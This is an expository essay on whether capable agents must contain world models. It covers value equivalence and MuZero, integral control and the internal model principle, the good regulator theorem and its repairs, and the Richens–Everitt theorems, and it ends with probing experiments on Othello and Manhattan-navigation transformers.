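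A planner that considers every possible policy doesn't need a perfect model, according to Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They require a model to give the right final values for each policy, but not the right update for every function along the way. Under this looser definition, some wrong models still qualify even when Π contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. The randomly coloured floor is a harmless error of this kind. But the proof holds the rewards fixed, so it no longer applies if the owner starts rewarding only red. The proof also requires the full set of deterministic policies, those that always pick the same action in the same state. If a designer leaves one out, the planner may miss the best policy.

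The 2020 paper also tests the idea on small problems, such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers limited the capacity of their models, trained some to predict transitions and others to be value equivalent, and used both kinds to plan. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. The researchers tested each policy only on the task its model was built for, so the experiments show that leaving things out can help, but not how much it hurts performance when the task changes.

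### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, is the best-known planner of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned moves with a perfect simulator of the game's rules, but MuZero had to learn a substitute. *OptionZero* (2025) describes MuZero's three networks. One turns an observation, such as a board position, into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The last estimates the value of an internal state and which actions look promising. MuZero uses these networks to search through possible sequences of moves before choosing a move.

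Its training minimises a sum of errors:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error + c‖θ‖²

The last term discourages large network weights θ, but no term penalises the model for representing the board inaccurately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the network that predicts the next internal state has no training target of its own and learns only through its effect on the other predictions. Even so, MuZero equalled AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and did better on Atari games than systems that learned without a model, according to *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) adds that MuZero stopped using illegal moves after some training, though nobody had given it the rules.

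In their 2021 paper on value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues link this success to the theory. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in a model's values, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards proper value equivalence. It is harder to guarantee what such training will learn. The 2026 work on cost-driven learning looks for guarantees in linear systems with random noise, which are far simpler than Go.

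MuZero is good evidence that a planner doesn't need a faithful picture of its environment. But Go has the same rules and the same goal in every game, and the theory gives no reason to expect a model trained to win to be useful for another goal, such as capturing as few stones as possible. A self-driving car may be able to ignore the colour of most nearby vehicles, but colour matters when one of them is a fire engine.

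### Holding a temperature without a model of the room

Feedback allows a different kind of omission, because a controller that measures its own error can correct it without a model of the cause. Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If it is 5°C outside, holding the room at 20°C takes 1,500 watts. A designer who knew this could fix the heater at 1,500 watts, but the setting would be wrong as soon as the weather changed or somebody opened a window.

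A proportional controller instead measures the error e, the target temperature minus the actual one, and supplies heat in proportion to it. At 500 watts per degree, the room settles where 500e = 100(15 − e), which leaves it 2.5 degrees too cold. It can't settle at 20°C, because with no error there would be no heat. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, explain that engineers first dealt with this by adding a constant, called reset, which somebody adjusted by hand. Integral action does the adjusting automatically. The controller adds up the error over time and supplies heat u according to

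u = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt,

where K_p and K_i are constants that the designer chooses. While the room is too cold the sum keeps growing, and while it is too warm the sum shrinks. The sum stays constant only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at the target. Here the integral term ends up supplying 1,500 watts. If an open window doubles the heat loss, the term climbs to 3,000. Neither the outside temperature nor the room's heat loss appears anywhere in the formula.

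Åström and Hägglund (2019) note that the result also holds for nonlinear processes. They discuss PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which combine proportional and integral terms with a term based on the error's rate of change. They make an educated guess that companies install billions of control loops every year.

The room's temperature must settle. If the heater responds slowly and K_i is too large, the controller keeps adding heat after enough is on its way. The temperature then rises too high, falls too low, and can swing more widely each time. So the designer must know roughly how strongly and how quickly the room responds, even though the controller contains no model of it.

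A single integrator also leaves an error when the disturbance drifts steadily. If the outside temperature falls by a degree an hour, the heat the room needs rises by 100 watts an hour. With K_i at 200 watts per degree-hour, the integral term grows that fast only if the room stays half a degree too cold. According to the lecture notes *PI control*, one integrator removes the error for a constant signal, leaves a fixed error for a steadily rising one, and falls further and further behind an accelerating one. Adding a second integrator removes the error for the steady rise.

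Feedback works for heating a living room, where an error of half a degree hardly matters, but it is much less useful where the first error is a disaster. A car can stay in its lane by correcting small drifts, but it has to brake before it hits a lorry, so its designers have to build in a way to anticipate where the lorry will be.

### The internal model principle

Integral action works without a model of the room, but in a sense it does contain a model of outside signals. Engineers call the general result the internal model principle, after Francis and Wonham's *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). Francis and Wonham had stated it for linear systems a year earlier, in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. The principle applies to a controller that has to keep the error at exactly zero in the long run, even after small changes in the system's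 parameters. Such a controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback loop must contain a model of the dynamics of the outside signals that the controller has to follow or resist.

The controller needs a model of the signals, not of the plant (the system being controlled). A constant outside temperature w obeys the equation dw/dt = 0. When the error is zero, an integrator's stored sum obeys the same equation, so the integrator is the model. If the outside temperature follows a smooth daily wave and w is its deviation from the average, then d²w/dt² = −ω²w, with ω = 2π/24 per hour. Perfect control then requires an oscillator with a 24-hour period inside the controller. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that knowledge of the plant helps to keep the loop stable, but that the principle doesn't require a copy of the plant. The principle also doesn't require the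 controller to resemble the person who used to adjust the heater.

A model of the signals isn't sufficient either. Course notes from Purdue University give an example where the controller contains the right model but the error grows without limit because the loop is unstable.

The principle applies only when the error must be exactly zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that feedback alone can make the error small if the controller reacts strongly enough. A proportional controller set to 5,000 watts per degree would leave the example room only 0.3 degrees too cold. An owner who accepts that error doesn't need an integrator, though reacting so strongly makes a real heating system with delays more likely to become unstable.

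Exactness becomes a serious problem when signals are complicated. An integrator can model any constant signal without calibration, since every constant obeys the same equation, but a daily oscillator set to 25 hours would drift out of step with the weather. In *Regulation without calibration* (2025), Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues consider the need for calibration the main obstacle to applying the theory more widely, because in a variable environment there may be no true setting to find. They suggest controlling the timing of events and letting the path between them vary. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave the same neuron the same input 25 times. Its spikes soon drifted apart from one trial to the next when the current was steady, but came at almost the same times when the current fluctuated identically in every trial. A prosthetic leg might also benefit from control of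 timing, since the timing of its heel strike matters more than the exact path of its knee. The approach is still a proposal, and Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a theory of event regulation yet.

### Does a thermostat have a model?

People outside engineering sometimes cite the principle, along with the older good regulator theorem, as proof that any competent agent needs an internal model of the world. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), objects that the principle's definition of a model is far too broad. Wonham's 2018 version, which also covers nonlinear systems, counts a controller as containing a model if it runs on its own whenever there is no error and its states match the states of the outside world one to one. Thobani argues that the spring in a bicycle's suspension, which has a different length for each height of the ground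 under the wheel, meets both conditions. It would then contain a model of the terrain, though it predicts nothing about the road ahead. Thobani thinks a real model has to make predictions that represent things in the world and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

Richard Kennaway, a computer scientist, had made a related complaint in an online essay, *Without models*, arguing that a control system can work with no model of what it controls. A thermostat's designer needs a model, if only to know that the heating should come on when the room is cold, but the thermostat doesn't contain it. Kennaway defined a model as having quantities that correspond to properties of the thing it models and relate to one another as those properties do. He had programmed a simulated walking robot that coped with wind and with a shove from a simulated hand, using simple feedback loops to control its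 joints, with no variable that represented the wind or the hand.

When readers answered that such a robot must have an "implicit" model, Kennaway replied that people use the phrase when they have looked for a model and found none. If every working device has an implicit model, saying that a device has one adds nothing to saying that it works.

One reader defended the phrase as useful for repairs, because an engineer fixing somebody else's faulty controller can ask what its design assumes about the world and which of those assumptions are false. Another reader argued that a thermostat has a model because its state carries information about the room. Kennaway pointed out that this is already called mutual information, and that the term covers far more than models.

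Integral action is a harder case for Kennaway than these replies suggest. Once the room has settled, the integral term matches the heat the room is losing, 1,500 watts with the window shut and 3,000 with it open. The controller therefore contains a quantity that corresponds to something outside it, but it can't calculate what will happen when somebody shuts the window. It keeps supplying too much heat until the temperature rises and the error changes sign. A simple on-off thermostat has no integral term.

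Kennaway therefore seems right that these devices lack a model that predicts, which is the sense of "model" most people care about. His critic is also right that they rely on assumptions. The heater must warm the room, respond quickly enough and have spare power, and the demand for heat must not change too fast. These assumptions have to be accurate, but a simulation of the room would need far more of them.

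### Enough examples to do without rules

Feedback requires a measurable error, and a system usually has none when it must recognise a stranger's face, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that it can do this well without learning any underlying rules. On their view, brains and artificial neural networks both adjust enormous numbers of connections to fit enormous numbers of examples, so a new case usually falls between familiar ones and the network interpolates. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which produced wings without a theory of aerodynamics.

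They demonstrate the idea with a sine wave. They trained a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights on 10,000 slightly noisy points from the curve, all with x between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as good as the true formula's inside the training range but badly wrong outside it. They trained a second network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It could also continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which they had kept out of its training, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

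Knowing the formula clearly helps in this case, but Hasson and colleagues then tested a curve that was a sine wave only between −5 and 5. Outside that range, it followed an arbitrary path generated by a random walk. Somebody who had worked out the sine rule from the middle section would be wrong everywhere else. The same network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points accurately throughout. A rule helps outside the data only if it continues to hold there, as astronomers discovered when they used Newton's law to look for the planet Vulcan.

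Large networks don't always generalise, even inside the range. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels. It memorised nearly all of them but learned nothing it could apply to new images. With the correct labels, the same network learned to classify new images well, because only those labels had a pattern to find. Besides a structured world, Hasson and colleagues say generalising requires dense and wide sampling, a network with enough capacity, a suitable training goal, and some limit on fitting noise.

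Hasson and colleagues' main practical example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It could recognise people who were not in its training data, with 95 to 99% accuracy on standard tests. They expect that the same network, if trained only on Western faces, would do worse on East Asian ones. It would have learned the faces in its data rather than a general rule about faces.

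The size of a dataset matters less than whether it covers the cases that will come up, and coverage gets harder as the number of relevant factors grows. Suppose a dataset covers 95% of what will occur on each of twenty independent factors, such as lighting, speed and road surface. A new situation will fall inside the covered range on all twenty only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Hasson and colleagues argue that real factors are seldom independent, which partly answers this problem. FaceNet, for example, reduces an image of 145,200 numbers to 128 and can still tell people apart. How much this helps with a task such as driving depends on how many independent factors the task has, and their argument doesn't include that number.

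Interpolation can also fail in the middle of the data. If someone pushes a barometer's needle down by hand, a network trained on years of ordinary readings will predict rain, because low readings appear thousands of times in its data. Training it on more ordinary readings would only make it more confident in the wrong prediction.

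## Theorems on what a capable agent must have learned

Perhaps any system that still forecasts the weather correctly after someone pushes the barometer's needle down must have learned something about causes. Several theorems make versions of this claim precise. They assume that an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, does well across a range of situations, and from this they derive what its choices must reveal about the world.

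### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results is also the weakest. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that controlling a system well requires making a model of it. They thought the proof would give brain science a theoretical foundation, since a brain that keeps its body alive is also a regulator.

In their setting, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator may choose at random, so Conant and Ashby describe it by the probability of each action in each state. They count it as successful if its outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy:

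H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy follows a fixed rule, r = h(s), which gives one action for each state.

To see why, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Always choosing whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more lopsided and so lower the entropy, which means the original regulator can't have been optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that produces the same outcome in two states, but tosses a coin between that outcome and another in the third, gets the first outcome five times in six, for an entropy of 0.65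 bits. If it always chose the first outcome in the third state too, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves the fixed rule. They accept that a regulator with unnecessary complexity can be just as successful without being a model.

In the theorem, "model" means only this rule, and the rule can be trivial. If a ship's captain stays in port every day, her ship has the same uneventful day whatever the weather, so the entropy is zero. Her rule assigns one action, staying in port, to every state of the weather. By the theorem's definition, her policy is a model of the weather, even though she never has to observe it. *A Straightforward Explanation* makes the same point about regulators that always do the same thing, and concludes that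 the theorem says little about models. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably heats the living room to 350°F (about 177°C) achieves very low entropy.

### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out another weakness of the 1970 proof, which lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out. Wentworth gives the regulator only some evidence X about the state S, and judges it by expected utility, the average value of its results. The best regulator without needless variation then acts as if it had calculated P(S | X), the probability of each state given the evidence, and chosen its action from that. Like Friedman's billiard player, it may not actually have made the calculation. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this work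 to outcomes that are partly random.

Wentworth then adds conditions that force the regulator to hold a model. Suppose the captain studies the sky and her instruments in the morning, and in the evening receives a letter stating the penalty for missing tomorrow's voyage. She has to decide whether to sail using the letter and a short note she wrote that morning. The penalty for sailing into a storm is 10.

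If missing a voyage always costs 1, she should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below 10%, and her note needs only one word, "sail" or "stay". But if the letter might give any cost from 0 to 10, she has to record the chance itself. For example, if missing a voyage costs 2.5, she should sail when the chance of a storm is 20% and stay when it is 30%. Any two different chances lead to different decisions at some cost. She can leave out everything else she saw, such as the colour of the clouds.

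Wentworth proves this in general. If a regulator makes optimal decisions, must carry information from one time to another, carries as little as possible, and may face enough different problems later, then the information it carries is equivalent to P(S | X). The variety of later problems is the important condition, and value equivalence showed a similar pattern, since each extra function a planner had to get right reduced the ways its model could be wrong. Wentworth's result covers only optimal decisions made from the smallest possible memory. Knowing P(S | X) also doesn't require knowing the mechanism that produces S, just as a captain can know the chance of a storm without knowing what causes one.

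### A jammed barometer

Causal knowledge matters once somebody interferes with the captain's instruments. Suppose storms occur on 20% of days, and her barometer is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a storm. Staying in port now always means a loss of 1, and sailing into a storm still means a loss of 10.

If she follows the needle, she stays in port on 26% of days, 18% with correct storm warnings and 8% with false alarms. Those days add 0.26 to her average daily loss. On another 2% of days the needle gives no warning and she sails into a storm, which adds 0.20, for a total of 0.46. Her average daily loss would be 1.0 if she always stayed in port and 2.0 if she always sailed, so following the needle is the best she can do.

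Then the needle jams on "fair". Under the same policy, she now goes out every day and loses 2.0 a day. A captain who knew about the jam, and that the needle only indicates the weather, would ignore it and stay in port for a payoff of 1.0.

The second captain couldn't have learned this from the logbook. If the needle controlled the weather, the logbook could show the same number of storms under each reading. But jamming the needle on "fair" would then cut the chance of a storm to 2.7%, the same as on any "fair" day in the log. Her average loss from sailing would be only 0.27 a day, and she should go out every morning. So how she responds to a jam she knows about shows whether she thinks the weather moves the needle or the needle controls the weather.

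### Richens and Everitt's theorem

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) generalizes this result. It describes the environment as a set of variables joined by causal arrows, including all the common causes. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. An observer knows the agent's utility function, which in the captain's case is the list of costs. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the result, just as sailing doesn't change the weather. The right decision must also depend on the probabilities, because an agent with one action that is always best doesn't need to know anything.

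The shifts include what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value. For example, an intervention could fix the needle on "fair", make it read three units too high, or swap its two readings. The shifts also include mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. The agent knows which shift applies but gets no practice under it. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best policy for the shifted conditions.

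If the agent has no regret under any mixture of interventions on any of the variables, its policies determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, for example where a variable changes the spread of the results but never their average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with small regret.

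Their proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the needle has jammed, and somebody who can calm the sea does so with probability q each day. The captain knows q but not whether it has happened today. Sailing now costs 10 × 0.2 × (1 − q) on average, and staying costs 1, so she should switch from staying to sailing when q passes one half. An observer who doesn't know how common storms are can write their frequency as p and solve

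10 × p × (1 − q) = 1

with q = 0.5, which gives p = 0.2. If the captain tolerates a regret of 0.1 a day, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55. The observer's answer would then fall between about 0.18 and 0.22. Richens and Everitt use mixtures like these to recover the rest of the model, including causal links between variables the agent never sees.

One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk. She moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep making good decisions after any such move, she needs a good approximation of how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

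The theorem also limits what can be learned from training data. The captain's logbook fits both directions of cause, so no learning method can use it alone to produce a policy that works under every shift. The method would also need assumptions or experimental data.

An agent can also adapt by practicing after the shift. A captain who keeps sailing with the jammed needle will meet a storm about once every five voyages, and after several of them she may stop trusting the needle without understanding why it fails. The theorem doesn't cover her, because it concerns agents that must perform well in the new conditions without retraining. Whether learning this way is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does.

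### Reading a model off an agent's goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent competent at enough different goals in the same environment must have an internal model of that environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that machines could behave intelligently without such a model by reacting to the world, which he called its own best model.

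The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions available and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A "world model" here means the full set of these probabilities.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals on its longest list. The agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving any goal of that depth or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices, with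 an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's manoeuvre for reaching its charger works 80% of the time, and the robot can drive away afterwards and try again. The observer asks it to make ten attempts and either succeed at most seven times or succeed more than seven times. The second goal is more likely, at 68%, so the best possible robot chooses it. If the observer raises the number from seven to eight, "at most eight" becomes more likely, at 62%, and the robot changes its choice. The observer can infer from that change that the manoeuvre works between about 74% and 84% of the time. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 79.4% to 80.4%. Richens and colleagues show how to recognise the change from the agent's actions, so the observer needs no access to the robot's program.

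A less competent robot may change its choice too early or too late, which blurs the estimate. For a true probability of 80%, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate δ | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

A robot that pursues goals with 500 sub-goals and succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible robot reveals about as much as a far more reliable robot pursuing goals with 50 sub-goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than in the general formula, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

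The formula allows large relative errors about rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 50 can be wrong about its probability by 0.0067, nearly seven times the true value. The agent could meet the theorem's standard while treating the event as impossible, which is a serious gap for any device whose worst accidents are rare.

Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices can't be used to derive a useful bound on any transition probability. The agent only has to identify the action most likely to succeed. A robot with two routes to its charger makes the same choice whether the routes succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. An agent's choices reveal more when its goals take several steps, because it has to compare the probabilities of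 whole sequences of outcomes.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. At least in an environment this small, the method therefore works under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes.

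The original proof also assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they see only in part. The paper also shows that an agent which is optimal on goals with only two sub-goals contains enough information to reconstruct its environment. But hidden states limit what anyone can recover. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no observer could work them out from the agent's behaviour.

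### New tasks and new domains

The two theorems by Richens and his colleagues differ in how much causal knowledge an agent needs. An agent can cope with any new task in a familiar environment if it knows the transition probabilities. To cope with new domains, where the environment has changed, it also has to know how variables that appear together are causally related.

Suppose the captain sees the weather and the needle together each day, and knows how likely each combination is to follow any other. She can then plan for any goal involving the two, such as reaching three ports in a row without meeting a storm. She can do this without knowing whether the weather moves the needle or the needle moves the weather, because the probabilities are the same either way. She needs to know the direction only when somebody jams the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new domains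 takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new tasks.

The transition probabilities do contain some causal information, because they describe what follows from the agent's own actions. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, explain when a model learned from records also contains this information. The recorded actions have to be random, or the records have to include everything that influenced both the action and its result. If an earlier captain sailed only after checking the swell, and never wrote the swell down, her log will make sailing look safer than it is. The log predicts well what happened on the days she chose to sail, but poorly what would happen if somebody else sailed on a random day. Cars trained to copy recorded drivers can make related mistakes.

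Kori and Russo note that even researchers who stress causal reasoning often use "world model" to mean only a model of transitions. Being told that a system "has a world model" may therefore not be enough to know whether it would cope with a jammed instrument.

### How much the theorems ask

No real device is likely to fully meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem, because the agent has to do well under every mixture of interventions on every variable, including changes nobody could make, such as calming the sea with probability one half. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on the same framework and calls an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every shift. This idealisation is useful for proving theorems, but engineers would struggle to test whether a device meets it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned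 less of the causal model. The jam, for instance, requires the captain to know about one arrow.

The theorem also implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under at least one shift, but it doesn't identify that shift or establish whether it will happen. If the captain never notices jams, she still loses less by obeying the needle than by always staying in port, as long as the needle is jammed on fewer than about 35% of days. If it jams on one day in a hundred, spotting and understanding the jam reduces her average loss by only 0.01 a day. The reduction would be nine times as large if the needle jammed only during storms. So a designer needs to know how often shifts occur and how much loss they cause to judge what a causal model is worth.

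The 2024 proof excluded actions that affect the outcome by changing the environment, although most useful actions change the world. This restriction matters less than it first appeared to. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to hold without it, and according to Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to agents that make a series of decisions and change their environment as they go.

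Yamin and colleagues drop a different assumption of the earlier theorems, that the agent knows which environment or shift it faces. A captain, for instance, isn't told when her needle has jammed. On any one morning, a working needle that reads "fair" looks the same as a jammed one, but she should sail only if the needle is working. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must have something different in its memory in each. For example, the captain could count how many "fair" readings she gets in a row. If days are independent, a working needle gives ten in a row only about 5% of the time.

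This result doesn't mean that the memory contains a model of how the barometer works, since a note to ignore the needle would be enough. Proving that the memory contains a model requires a stronger assumption. If the memory also lets the agent predict its prospects for a rich enough set of one-step test goals, an observer can use the memory to approximately reconstruct how the current environment responds to actions.

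*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats the problem as one of design. Its planner starts with a causal model, treats possible shifts as interventions on it, and tracks how likely each state and each shift is. A captain planning this way would trust the needle less after every "fair" reading. The method shows how an agent could use a causal model to cope with an unannounced change, but somebody must first supply the model.

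### Whether the agent uses the model

An observer may be able to recover a model from an agent that never uses one. Suppose an engineer calculates the robot's best action for every goal in advance and stores the answers in a table, where the robot looks up what to do. An observer could still offer it either-or goals and work out from its choices that its manoeuvre succeeds 80% of the time. The table contains that information because the engineer used it to calculate the actions, but the robot never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

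A table becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. An agent with limited memory might save space by storing the transition probabilities once and working out each answer when needed. This argument is close to Wentworth's condition that storing information carries a penalty, and it makes a working internal model plausible in a very general agent, but it isn't part of the 2025 proof. To find out whether a particular network uses a model, a researcher has to look inside it and test whether changing the supposed model changes the network's behavior.

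Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give the observer an even larger role in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model, but show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. This result avoids the empty rules of the 1970 theorem, although it is open to Kennaway's complaint about "implicit" models that every working device turns out to have.

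The 2024 and 2025 theorems are less open to that complaint, because they recover facts about the environment that could have been otherwise. An observer who infers from the robot's choices that the manoeuvre works 80% of the time can check how often it actually works. The two figures match because the robot is assumed to be competent. If the robot acted consistently on mistaken beliefs, the same procedure would recover those beliefs.

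Richens and Everitt argue from this that researchers could extract an interpretable causal model of a system from a network that controls it robustly enough. This would be useful because engineers increasingly use networks to control systems that nobody fully understands, such as the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. But researchers would first have to establish that the controller copes with a very wide range of interventions, and good performance in normal operation doesn't show that.

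### The environment or the replaced mechanism

All these theorems require the agent to have information about its environment, such as storms, needles and chargers, but they place no condition on how its parts are arranged. Richens and Everitt stress that their result holds regardless of how the agent was trained or built. A prosthetic leg that met their conditions would have to encode a good causal model of its wearer and the ground, but not of muscle. Conant and Ashby made a similar point about the heart, writing that engineers who understand pumping know what a heart ought to do and have no reason to copy its method slavishly.

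A self-driving car's environment includes human drivers. If the car has to cope with interventions on those drivers, such as a new speed limit or a road full of tourists, the theorem implies that it must have learned something about what causes people to drive as they do.

The theorem does apply to the replaced mechanism if the task is to match it. If engineers judge an artificial knee by how closely it moves as the natural knee would have moved, the workings of the natural knee help determine the score and so count as part of the environment. A device that kept a high score under every intervention on muscles, tendons and nerves would have to encode an approximate causal model of them. The same reasoning supports Linssen and Koene's demand that a brain emulation share the brain's causal workings, if the emulation must do what the original person would have done after any injury, drug or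 disease. But it would only have to encode the same causal relations, and the proof doesn't show that its parts must be arranged like a brain's. Most people who buy an artificial knee want to walk without falling, and a device's score on that task depends on things like the floor, not on how the natural knee worked.

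## Experiments on networks whose true mechanism is known

The theorems show what an agent must have learned if it copes with many conditions. Researchers who train networks usually have a network that scores well on one kind of test, and they want to know how it does so. Nobody knows the true mechanism in a living brain or a human driver, so they can't compare the network with it. Some researchers have therefore generated data from known rules, trained networks on the data, and checked whether the networks had found the rules.

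### Good predictions from the wrong curve

Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, did this for models of neural activity. They generated artificial spikes from a hidden quantity x that slides downhill on a curve Φ while noise knocks it about:

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here ξ is the noise, D is a constant, and the artificial neuron's firing rate depends on x. The shape of the curve is the mechanism. If the curve has one valley, x hovers around a single value, but if it has two, x jumps between them, much as a patch of brain might switch between active and quiet states.

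Genkin and Engel then fitted a flexible model, which could give the curve almost any shape, to the spikes. Fitting changes the curve a little at a time, so it produces a long series of candidate models. Researchers usually keep the one that best predicts spikes held back from the fitting. But the predictions soon stopped improving while the curve kept changing. Many of the candidates predicted new spikes about equally well, and most of those had the wrong shape, so choosing the best predictor was an unreliable way to find the right mechanism.

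They had more success when they fitted separate models to two halves of the data and compared curves of similar complexity. A real valley tends to appear in both halves, while a valley produced by noise usually appears in only one. This works because a researcher can read the mechanism directly off the curve. A large neural network has no such curve, so researchers have to look for a mechanism inside it in other ways.

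### The board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The network received each game as a list of up to 60 moves, with no picture of the board and no rules. One version learned from championship games and another from about 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

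To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from the main network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. But a probe can pick up information that the main network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity until the probe's output matched a slightly different board, for example one with a disc flipped. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone and scored the predictions against the same altered board. This is good evidence that the network used an internal board to choose its moves.

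The version trained on championship games had learned much less. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave both versions pairs of different openings that led to the same board. The version trained on random games usually allowed the same continuations after both openings, but the championship version usually didn't. When the researchers forced unusual moves into a game, the championship version failed immediately, while the other still played almost perfectly.

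Even a network that tracks an Othello board may keep only what its task requires. In their 2025 work on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and retrained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board, much as in a value-equivalent model. Learning to predict moves still helped with other questions. A transformer trained this way could be retrained to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

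### Directions through Manhattan

The main experiment in the 2024 work used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or south-west. They then trained transformers on these routes to predict the next direction, without including the map in the training data.

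One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

A model's ability to choose legal turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

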